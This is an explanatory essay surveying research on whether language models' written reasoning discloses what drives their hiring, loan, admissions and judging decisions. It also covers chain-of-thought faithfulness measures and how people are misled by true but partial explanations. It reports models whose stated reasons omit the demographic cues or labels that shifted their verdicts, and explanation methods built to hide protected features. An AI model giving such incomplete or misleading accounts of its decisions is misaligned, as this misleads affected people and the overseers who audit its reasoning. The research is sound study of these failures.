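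Earlier researchers had to decide in advance which features to test. In this study, a language model read 30 sample inputs for each task and proposed features that might influence a biased human. A second model wrote the paired versions, and a third checked whether the reasoning mentioned the features. Testing many features would produce some false alarms, so the researchers divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of features. They also had a model discard features whose paired versions also differed in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates.

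### Seven models, three tasks

The study covered three of Google's models (Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview job candidates (1,336 pairs of a CV and a job description), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit students to a selective university (1,500 synthetic applications).

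| Task | Models with an unverbalised gender bias | Size in percentage points | Models with an unverbalised race or ethnicity bias | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect in the table favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. So the applicants here with the same kind of complaint as the woman under Rule A are mostly men and members of the majority. The search also found biases not directly related to a protected feature. Three models favoured loan applications in flawless English over the same applications with mistakes, and two favoured a formal tone over a casual one.

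The paper's examples show several ways that accurate sentences can support opposite decisions. In one, the model weighs the same fact differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash read an application from a student with top grades and a modest score on the SAT, an American admissions test. It rejected the student when the name was Christopher, describing the score as a significant hurdle, but admitted the student when the name was Christina, writing that the score might not fully reflect her ability.

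In another case, the reasoning raises a doubt about only one of the applicants. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When he was described as Caucasian, the model rejected him for suspected fraud, reasoning that the income was far more than janitors usually earn. When he was described as African American, it called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. The doubt is sensible, and a careful loan officer would have raised it in both cases. The explanation for the approval is therefore also incomplete, because it leaves out a reason for caution that the model gave for an otherwise identical applicant. Over 1,490 pairs, the model approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the cases where the decision reversed.

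To check their method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain loan applicants, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. The 52 reported effects are small, though, averaging 3.4 points, and 17 have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. This weakens the findings less than it might seem, because the researchers calculated the intervals with a formula for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing. The direction of an effect is also somewhat uncertain. Changing a name can alter more than a candidate's apparent sex, and the hiring task involved only one kind of job.

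The method can also miss biases. It tests only those the first model proposes, and it doesn't detect mentions by proxy, as when the reasoning cites an activity common in a group without naming the group.

Grok 4.1 Fast seems the most open of the seven models. For one feature related to race, 67.5% of its responses to the original applications mentioned the feature, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But openness explains only part of its good results. Of 30 features that were unverbalised biases in other models, 27 did not qualify in Grok, 10 because it mentioned them and 17 because the researchers detected no significant effect. Some of its mentions are of little use to an applicant. In loan decisions, its reasoning sometimes noted a person's background and described it as irrelevant to underwriting. If the background did change the decision, that statement would be false, which is worse than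 not mentioning the background. Yet it would still count as a mention under the definition, so the feature would be excluded.

### Hiring in a realistic setting

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had already found the gender and race effects in hiring, using the same CVs but choosing the features by hand. They mainly warn that instructions not to discriminate can appear to work in simple tests and then fail when the prompt contains the sort of context that a real employer would include.

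The earlier study found effects of 6 to 12 percentage points, compared with roughly 3 to 5 in the hiring task of the later study by Arcuschin and colleagues. Arcuschin and colleagues think the difference fits another finding from the earlier study, that the bias shrinks when the model reasons before it answers. Their method also excludes biases that the model mentions, which may tend to be larger.

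Karvonen and Marks also found directions that correspond to race and gender in the models' internal representations, the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. Intervening on those directions reduced the bias, which supports the view that the models respond to the demographic information itself and not only to some accidental difference between two versions of a CV.

Written reasoning does not generally remove bias. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions that invited a gender stereotype but contained too little information to answer, so "cannot be determined" was always correct. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's rate of correct answers from 43% to 76% on one set of questions, but lowered QwQ's from 85% to 68% on another. The researchers also trained programs to assess about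 27,000 of the reasoning texts. Texts that ended in a biased answer were logically coherent about as often as texts that ended in the correct one, so checking the logic would not have revealed which answers relied on a stereotype.

### When the reason comes after the verdict

Companies and researchers also use language models as judges that pick the better of two pieces of writing. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether invented labels would affect the verdicts of six models, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a line after each pair about each text's author or date, such as "written recently (in 2025)" for one and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" for the other, and then swapped the labels.

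Each label has two reported figures, a verdict shift and an acknowledgment rate. The verdict shift is how much more often the model picks the first text with one arrangement of the labels than with the other. The acknowledgment rate is how often the model's stated reason refers to the label. The model had to give its verdict first and then a brief reason, so the reason, unlike chain of thought, came too late to influence the verdict.

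| Label | Texts | Model | Verdict shift (points) | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | factual answers | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| New or old | stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| New or old | factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| Educated or uneducated author | stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | factual answers | Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 25% |
| Black or white author | factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 3, towards white | 46% |

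Some of the labels are arguably relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be outdated, so preferring the newer text isn't necessarily a fault. The case against the models is stronger for stories, where Claude 3 Haiku's preference was largest and it never mentioned the date.

The last two rows show the opposite mismatch. Gemma and Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity when it had little or no effect on their verdicts. So whether a model mentions ethnicity doesn't prove whether ethnicity affected its verdict.

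Marioriyad and colleagues found no systematic reliance on gender labels. Verdicts shifted by up to 6 points towards women and up to 4 towards men, with no consistent direction, and no model mentioned an author's gender. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gender biases in hiring, loans and admissions, because judging a story by a labelled author is a different task from judging a person. The test was also much smaller. With 100 pairs, a 3-point effect is about three verdicts, which would be very hard to distinguish from noise.

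### How an unmentioned cue shapes the reasoning

A cue that a model doesn't mention can still affect its answer by influencing the reasoning it writes beforehand. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced this process in *Thought Branches*, using a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They gave it multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each, they picked one text in which the model reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

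They then deleted the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of the text and had it continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The more sentences the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, although it could no longer see the hint. The hint had therefore affected the text itself, not only the final answer. The rate usually rose gradually from sentence to sentence. The hint also made the model less likely to go back and check its work. The word "Wait", which often signals such a check, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

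Macar and colleagues describe nudged reasoning, in which a hidden cue affects many small choices about which fact to recall and how to present it. There may therefore be no single false step for a reader to find. They regard the result as genuine but biased reasoning, rather than a made-up justification for an answer the model had already reached.

They also studied how Qwen3-8B evaluates job candidates, using eight CVs from Karvonen and Marks's materials on which its decisions varied. They kept each CV the same but changed the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each CV and name, replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, and grouped similar sentences. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified tended to lead to rejection. Sentences that helped a candidate's chances were somewhat more common when the name suggested a Black woman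 than when it suggested a white man, though the correlation was modest (0.25).

In a regression analysis, the presence or absence of certain kinds of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two. This estimate deserves some caution because the pattern was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs, and the analysis did not test the effect of changing the sentences.

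"He is overqualified" may be a real cause of a rejection, even though the applicant's name made the model more likely to write it. An auditor who changed only the name and kept the reasoning fixed would miss most of the name's effect. The tester who kept each employee's job fixed made the same mistake at the company where discrimination affected women's pay through their jobs.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

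Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. They often test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model runs a vast number of operations in parallel, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. Reasoning can omit the hint and still correctly report other influences on the answer.

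They used three kinds of hint. The first was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The second put the answer in metadata, extra lines of code attached to the question. The third used black squares to mark the correct answers in some worked examples and the suggested answer in the real question. With three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed the usual test. The researchers then ran other tests on the texts that failed. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% in one. In another, they made the model unlearn one step of its reasoning and checked whether it then answered differently.

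These tests show that much of the reasoning mattered, but they can't show that it was complete. The bank's answer under Rule A would also pass such a test, although it leaves out the applicant's sex.

#### Sampling until the model mentions the hint

Zaman and Srivastava's most original measure, faithful@k, asks how likely it is that at least one of k reasoning texts mentions the hint. They have the model answer the same question 128 times and keep the n responses that follow the hint. If c of these mention it, then for that question

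faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the probability that none of the k chosen responses mentions the hint. The researchers then average the result over all the questions. Their idea is that a model which never reports a hint will stay silent however often one asks, while a model that merely leaves things out will sometimes include it.

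| Model | Professor hint | Metadata hint | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | rises to nearly 90% with 16 samples | little change | little change |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | rises, but stays below 50% | little change | little change |
| Llama 3.3 70B | rises | limited change | limited change |
| Qwen 3 32B | rises | rises less | rises less |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness is incompleteness. They suggest that models may treat a person's recommendation as something to acknowledge, but not treat a piece of metadata or a black square that way.

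Critics can reply that the measure turns rare mentions into high scores. Suppose 100 responses follow the hint and 5 of them mention it. A single response picked at random has a 5% chance of mentioning the hint, but a random set of 16 drawn from the 100 has a 59% chance of including at least one that does. A loan applicant gets only one explanation. If the model mentions her ethnicity in 5% of its explanations, 95% of applicants in her position will hear nothing about it.

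Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the related objection that the measure relies on cherry-picking the occasional faithful run. They answer that if mentions occurred at random, the curves should rise similarly for every kind of hint, perhaps from different starting points. This isn't convincing, because different starting points can produce very different curves. If a model mentions the professor in 10% of its responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is about 81%. If it mentions the metadata in 0.1%, the chance is under 2%, and the curve looks flat. Also, by the researchers' own logic, continued failure to mention a hint across repeated samples is a sign of real unfaithfulness, which they found in the smaller models for two of the three hints.

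The measurement is also a problem, because the researchers used another language model to detect mentions and it often disagreed with their own annotations. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated some of their other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. But false alarms could still inflate faithful@k, because they accumulate across samples. If the detector wrongly reported a mention in one response out of 20, the score for 16 samples would exceed 50% even if the model never mentioned the hint. The flat curves for metadata and black squares suggest that false alarms were rare for those hints, but they may have been more common for the professor hint.

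Finally, Zaman and Srivastava sampled more responses instead of giving the model more room in each, because a model may stop early even when it has space to continue. Their results therefore show that the model can mention the hint, but not that a tight length limit had kept it from doing so.

#### Effects that pass through the reasoning

Their case doesn't depend on faithful@k alone. They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through reasoning that doesn't mention it. Let x be the question and c the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint, c_h the reasoning that the model writes in that case, and p the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. Averaging over questions,

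- direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept, and the indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed but the reasoning it led to is kept. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly positive in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect tended to be larger for the metadata hint, and the indirect effect for the black-squares hint. A positive indirect effect means the reasoning helped produce the answer. These results agree with *Thought Branches* and count against dismissing all such reasoning as rationalisation after the fact.

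It doesn't follow that the reasoning gives a reader what she needs. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), completeness is part of faithfulness, so "merely incomplete" is no defence. The paper sets three requirements for a prompt P, reasoning C and answer A:

1. Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
2. Completeness: once we know the reasoning, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
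3. Necessity: changing the reasoning would change the answer.

Jia and colleagues also report that models differ in how often they acknowledge a hint's influence. When a hint changed the answer to a hard science question, Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the influence in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Four more advanced models made these judgments. The figures are specific to the models and prompts tested, and the rates may be higher or lower for the more capable systems released since.

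The two sides largely agree that in the experiments the hint changes the answer, the reasoning often plays a real part, and the text often doesn't mention the hint. They disagree about whether to call this unfaithful. For an applicant, the omission matters more than the label, and an explanation can meet even the stricter definition and still have this omission. Suppose a sentence about Garcia's religion makes the model write that his debts are an insurmountable concern, and this reasoning then fully determines the rejection. The explanation meets all three requirements without mentioning religion. The reasoning is sufficient because it settles the answer, and necessary because different reasoning would have led to an approval. It is also complete in the mathematical sense, because once we know what the model wrote, also knowing his religion doesn't help us predict the decision.

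## What people conclude from a partial explanation

If a lender tells Miguel Garcia only that his debts are too high for his income, he will probably conclude that his religion made no difference. The lender hasn't said so, but Garcia could infer it from the lender's choice of words or from how causes work. Both kinds of inference are usually reliable, so people can reason sensibly from a true explanation and still end up with a false belief.

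### What silence suggests

The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners learn more than a speaker's words strictly mean, because they assume the speaker is cooperating and, among other things, giving as much information as the conversation requires. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student seeking a philosophy job and says only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because the teacher knows the student's work and what the reader wants to hear about, and would presumably have praised the student's philosophy if he could. Grice called this kind of unstated message an implicature.

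P can reason about the lender's letter in the same way. P asked why the system refused the loan, and a cooperative lender would mention everything important. The lender mentioned only the contract, so P can conclude that nothing else was important. This conclusion assumes that the lender knows how its system decides, realises P would care about bias, and is willing to admit to it. If P doubts any of these assumptions, the conclusion no longer follows.

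A speaker can also cancel an implicature without taking back anything she said. "Your contract was too short, but we haven't checked whether you would have got the loan otherwise" is consistent with the original letter, and it would stop P from assuming that a longer contract would be enough to get the loan.

### How one cause casts doubt on another

The other kind of reasoning doesn't involve a speaker. If the grass is wet, it may have rained. If you then find out that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because you no longer need it to explain the wet grass. Judea Pearl, Halpern's co-author, calls this "explaining away".

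Psychologists call it discounting when people give a cause less weight "if other causes are also present", as Harold Kelley put it in 1973 (quoted in Pirok, 1983, *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*). P would discount ethnicity in this way even if P had learned about the contract from a leaked copy of the lender's code, where nobody was choosing what to tell P.

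### Working out the numbers

Suppose P doesn't know the lender's rules before applying. P thinks there is a 30% chance that the lender will reject the application under a rule about contracts and a 20% chance that it will do so under a biased rule because of P's ethnicity. Assume these possibilities are independent and the lender has no other grounds for refusal. We can then imagine 1,000 lenders that P might be dealing with.

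| | Contract rule rejects P | Contract rule doesn't reject P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rule rejects P | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| No biased rule rejects P | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of these lenders, 560 give P the loan and 440 refuse it. A biased rule applies at 200 of the 440, so after a refusal P should think there is a 45% chance of bias.

P then learns that the contract was too short, which leaves the 300 lenders in the first column. A biased rule applies at 60 of them, so the probability falls to 20%. This discounting is correct here. The refusal made P more suspicious because bias would have explained it, but the short contract also explains the refusal, so P goes back to the original 20%. P has no reason to go lower, because the length of P's contract is not evidence of whether the lender is biased.

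However, P heard about the contract from the lender, so P may also draw a conclusion from what the lender left out. Suppose P assumes that biased lenders disclose their bias 90% of the time. Then 54 of the 60 biased lenders would have mentioned it, and 6 would have sent a letter about the contract alone. The 240 lenders without a biased rule would have sent the same letter. P would therefore put the chance of bias at 6 in 246, or 2.4%.

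If lenders in fact never disclose bias, all 300 send this letter and P should have stayed at 20%. P's estimate is about an eighth of that, and the gap of 17.6 percentage points is a measure of how misleading the letter is. The letter is true whichever of the 300 lenders sent it, and P's only mistake was assuming that lenders disclose bias.

Suppose the woman under Rule A thinks there is a 20% chance that the bank applies its minimum income only to women, and an 80% chance that it applies it to everyone. In both cases the bank would refuse her and "Your income is too low" would be true, so neither the refusal nor the explanation changes her estimate of the chance of bias. Her estimate falls only if she thinks the bank would have told her about the bias. If she puts the chance of that at 90%, her estimate drops to 2.4%, like P's.

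### When silence deserves trust

We can turn the example into a general condition. Let b be the probability of a problematic cause once the hearer knows that the cited cause is real, and let d be the probability that the explainer would disclose such a cause if there were one. Assume for now that explainers never report a problematic cause that doesn't exist.

An explainer can fail to mention bias for two reasons. Either there is bias and the explainer doesn't disclose it, which has probability b(1 − d), or there is no bias, which has probability 1 − b. Dividing the first of these by their sum gives

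P(bias | no mention of bias) = b(1 − d) / (1 − bd)

If b is 20%, as in P's case, the results are:

| How often the explainer discloses bias (d) | Probability of bias when the explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|
| never | 20% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

Now suppose the hearer wants the probability of bias to be no more than t before relying on the explanation. If t is lower than b, rearranging the formula shows that the explainer must disclose bias at a rate of at least

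d = (b − t) / (b(1 − t))

Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 20% chance that bias played a part in the decision, and the lender doesn't mention bias when explaining it. She can lower her estimate to 5% only if the lender discloses bias in at least 79% of the cases where it played a part. To lower it to 1%, she needs a disclosure rate of at least 96%. Applicants with more reason to suspect bias need a lender that discloses it more reliably. Someone who starts at 50%, perhaps because lenders have often discriminated against people like her, needs a rate of 95% to get to 5%.

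An explanation deserves the trust people put in it if the explainer discloses problematic causes at least as often as they assume. Its truth isn't enough, since the explanation is true in every row of the table. Two lenders could send the same letter, and only one of the letters might deserve P's trust. P can't tell which one by reading them, and needs to know something about how each lender behaves when it has a bias to report.

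Even an honest person can't disclose a cause they don't know about. Suppose a loan officer would tell applicants about any bias the lender found, but the lender's checks detect only 10% of biased rules. Then d is 10%, and after hearing only about the contract, P should lower the estimated chance of bias only from 20% to 18%. The officer's silence is almost as weak as evidence as a dishonest officer's. Language models can have the same problem. If d were 12.4%, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in the reversed loan decisions, silence would also lower a 20% estimate only to about 18%.

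If an explainer mentions ethnicity just as often when it made no difference as when it did, the hearer can't learn anything about bias from whether ethnicity is mentioned. Leaving ethnicity out is evidence against bias only if explainers are more likely to leave it out when there is no bias than when there is.

### What people infer from "because"

In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2021) give the example of a flatmate who has to pass two tests to get into medical school. You know she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but you have forgotten which. She tells you, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" You would probably guess that anatomy was her bad subject, though she didn't say so.

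The guess relies on a habit that psychologists had already documented. When an outcome needs two causes, people tend to cite the abnormal one, meaning the one that was unlikely or broke a rule. When either cause would have been enough, they tend to cite the normal one. Kirfel and her co-authors wanted to know whether listeners use this habit to interpret explanations.

Their first experiment had 154 participants, after the researchers excluded 56 for failing checks. Some watched animations in which two billiard balls had to get past barriers to knock a third ball through a gate. One barrier usually let balls through and the other usually stopped them. The rest saw two colleagues set off a motion detector by entering an office, one with their boss's permission and the other against his orders. When participants chose which cause to cite, they picked the abnormal one 89% of the time in versions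 where the outcome needed both causes, and 32% of the time in versions where one was enough.

They then read an explanation by a fictional participant called Ben, who had seen a similar event and cited one of the causes. They judged whether that cause was the normal or the abnormal one. On a scale from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal), the average answer was 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when one was enough. So people were fairly confident that Ben had cited the abnormal cause in the first case, but leaned only slightly towards the normal one in the second.

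The second experiment reversed the task. Its 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer from Ben's explanation whether the outcome had needed both causes. On a scale where 100 means definitely both, participants answered 74 on average when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one.

Kirfel and colleagues compare these answers with what Bayes' rule would predict from the participants' own choices. In this experiment, participants had cited the abnormal cause 87% of the time when the outcome needed both causes and 33% of the time when one was enough. If both structures are equally likely beforehand, an explanation that cites the abnormal cause should make someone 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 72.5% sure that both were necessary, which is very close to the average answer of 74. For the normal cause, the paper gives a prediction of 27.5%, also very close to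 the average answer. But this seems to be a slip, because the same formula gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 16%. So when the explanation cited the normal cause, participants reasoned in the right direction but more cautiously than the formula predicts.

These habits give the woman more reason than P to lower her estimate of the chance that discrimination played a part. Under Rule A, the refusal needed both causes, and her sex is the abnormal one because discrimination breaks a rule and a minimum income doesn't. If banks mentioned the abnormal cause 89% of the time in such cases, as the participants did, she could reasonably lower her estimate from 20% to under 3% when the bank mentions only her income. Under Rule B, either cause is enough, and people usually cite the normal one. If lenders mentioned the abnormal cause only 32% of the time, P's estimate should fall only to about 15%, since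 even a speaker with nothing to hide might tell P about the contract and leave out ethnicity.

We can't infer from these figures how real lenders behave. The participants could cite only one cause and had no reason to conceal the other, whereas a lender can mention both and may be sued if it does.

The experiments do suggest how applicants go wrong, though. As the paper points out, if you know that a speaker always cites abnormal causes, you can't tell from his explanation whether the outcome needed both the abnormal cause and the normal one. The participants knew nothing about Ben's habits, and they seem to have assumed that he would cite the cause they would have cited. In the second experiment, 80 people had themselves cited the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary and the normal one when either was enough. Their answers differed by 59 points depending on which cause Ben cited,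 compared with about 31 points among people who had cited the same kind of cause in both situations. Similarly, an applicant who would have admitted to the bias in the lender's place may assume that the lender would have too.

### When people discount too much

Discounting alone should never lower P's estimate below 20%, but people may go lower. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977) proposed that people stop looking for causes once they have found a minimal set that would have been sufficient, and then ignore or dismiss any others. They called this the principle of minimal causation.

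*Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* reports experiments in which people read descriptions of events and judged how likely it was that various possible causes had contributed. One group learned that a particular cause had definitely contributed, and judged only the other one. Kelley's account implies that people should become less sure about a cause as soon as they hear of a second possible one. In the first experiment, the presence of a second possible cause made no difference to people's estimates, but learning that it had contributed lowered their estimates for the first. In another experiment, though, the presence of a second possible cause did make people think it less likely that the first had been present at all.

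If people do reason this way, a logically sufficient reason stops them from asking further questions. P learns that the contract was short, sees that this was enough for a refusal, and never considers ethnicity. This could happen even if P has no particular view about the lender's honesty. The woman under Rule A may also stop asking, but because she wrongly thinks her low income was sufficient.

In the final experiment, people discounted less when Shaklee and Fischhoff motivated them more and confronted them with their own discounting. An applicant with a lot at stake might therefore be harder to mislead than someone reading about an event in a psychology experiment, particularly if somebody reminds her that a refusal can have several causes.

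### Misleading with true statements

Some people take advantage of these inferences. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied how often people palter, as Mary did about her ex-boyfriend, and how others react when they find out. They distinguish paltering from a lie of omission, in which the deceiver doesn't correct a mistaken belief. If P says, "At least it had nothing to do with my ethnicity," and a loan officer who knows about the bias keeps quiet, that is a lie of omission.

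In one of their studies, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either tell the truth or lie that it had never had problems. Others could either tell the truth or palter, by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before. The truth gave them a 30% chance of earning a dollar, the palter 60% and the lie 80%. Although lying paid better, only 55% of those who could lie did so, while 71% of those who could palter did. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie, at 4.1 compared with 2.1 on a scale of 1 to 7.

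Another study looked at the effect on the person being misled. Eighty students each played the owner of some land and negotiated with a buyer whom the researchers had trained. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer secretly planned to develop it commercially. When the owner asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying that the company had only developed residential property before.

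| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price owners would accept | Honesty rating once owners knew the truth (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter misled the owners almost as much as the lie did and cost them nearly as much. The differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference. Before the owners learned the truth, they trusted all the buyers about equally, so they couldn't tell from the conversation which ones deserved that trust, just as P can't tell from the letter.

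A third study, in which 155 people imagined a similar negotiation, also found no significant difference between how unethical they considered the palter and the lie. In two further studies, Rogers and colleagues found that people who paltered considered it more moral than their counterparts did. They suggest that palterers focus on having told the truth, while their targets focus on having been misled. In the last study, participants judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered it. This suggests that people would judge a loan officer who mentions only the contract to hide the bias more harshly because P asked why the system had refused the loan.

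The researchers also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, of whom 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they told outright lies in at least some. This result needs more caution than the others. Harvard investigators concluded that one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page where her co-authors report where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors say she helped to collect the data for this survey but not for any of the other studies. The fourth says he doesn't know.

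### Whether misleading is better than lying

Many people agree with palterers that misleading someone with the truth is less bad than lying. One argument is that a liar is responsible for the false statement, whereas someone who is misled draws the false conclusion herself and could have asked another question.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is not in itself better than lying, though she allows exceptions for some special settings, such as courtrooms. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks a visitor whether her son is well. The visitor saw him the day before, when he was happy and healthy, but knows that he died soon afterwards. Saying "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" seems no better than saying "He's fine." In another example, a man wants to kill a guest who has a peanut allergy, so he cooks her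 meal in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in it, he truthfully says no. It would be absurd to give him credit for avoiding a lie. Saul also thinks we can learn something about someone's character from their decision to mislead rather than lie.

Her conclusion seems right for loans. The argument that the hearer could have asked more questions is weak when the hearer has received a standard letter and doesn't know there is anything else to ask. A misleading explanation is worse than a lie in one respect, since checking the stated reason won't expose it. But the misleading letter does give P a correct fact about the contract. This could be useful if someone removes the biased rule, because P will then need only a longer contract to get the loan.

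Software that searches for the nearest successful application presumably doesn't intend to deceive anyone, so it can't palter. It can still mislead P, as can a loan officer who doesn't know about the bias. The gap between the probability P assigns to bias and the probability supported by the explainer's actual practice doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

P can reasonably expect the lender to have checked what the explanation leaves out, because the lender sends it in its own name in reply to P's question. This answers a critic who could object that Grice's reasoning applies only to cooperative speakers, so P shouldn't treat a program's output as though a person had chosen the words. Whether the software has intentions matters more to who is to blame than to what P can expect. If nobody intended to deceive P, the blame may lie with the people who chose a method that leaves out protected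 features and didn't look into what applicants would conclude from its output. People who deliberately produce misleading explanations of AI systems are responsible in the same way as any other palterer.

### How explanations of AI affect users

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give an example of what they call a cherry-picked explanation. A lender tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had had an income above $3,000, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. It deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man and nothing else had been different. Because she hears only about the three large changes, she may well conclude that she was nowhere near qualifying.

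The paper also distinguishes the question "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not credit-worthy?" An applicant given a partial explanation that cites her income may think it answers both. She would then falsely believe both that the lender treated her fairly and that she is not credit-worthy.

The best-known experiment on omitted protected features is in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020). The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts a system should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected mainly to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted it to use were whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had previously missed a court date. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the students' preferred facts.

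Forty-one of the students took part in the main study. Each saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and said whether they would trust the system enough to use it. The explanations all matched the classifier's predictions in at least 97% of cases.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Students who trusted the system |
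|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | yes | no | 9.1% |
| Explanation | yes | yes | 10% |
| Explanation | no | no | 70% |
| Explanation | no | yes | 88% |

The students' comments confirmed that their trust depended mainly on whether they saw race and gender in the explanation. They seem to have reasoned as Grice would expect, taking the absence of race and gender as evidence that the classifier didn't use them. They did this even though the researchers had told them the explanations showed only correlations, not causes.

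Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between 10% and 70% or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The last row differs from P's case because its explanation cites previous jail terms and missed court dates, which the classifier didn't use. That explanation is false about how the classifier works, not just incomplete. The explanation in the third row is closer to a true but partial one, and it still persuaded 70% of the students who saw it.

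Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students explore different explanations of the same classifier, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result fits the condition for trust. Users who can ask about race and get an informative answer no longer have to guess what its absence from the first explanation means.

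In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to identify someone's occupation from a short biography with the help of an AI recommendation. The explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the recommendation. When the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and obviously connected with gender, people overrode more of the recommendations that fitted a gender stereotype. When the words seemed relevant to the job, people relied on the recommendations in a way that reinforced stereotyped errors. The explanations didn't help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. An explanation that lists only respectable reasons can therefore affect the people who make decisions as well as the people they decide about. For example, a loan officer has less reason to question a refusal when the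 screen gives "short contract" as the reason.

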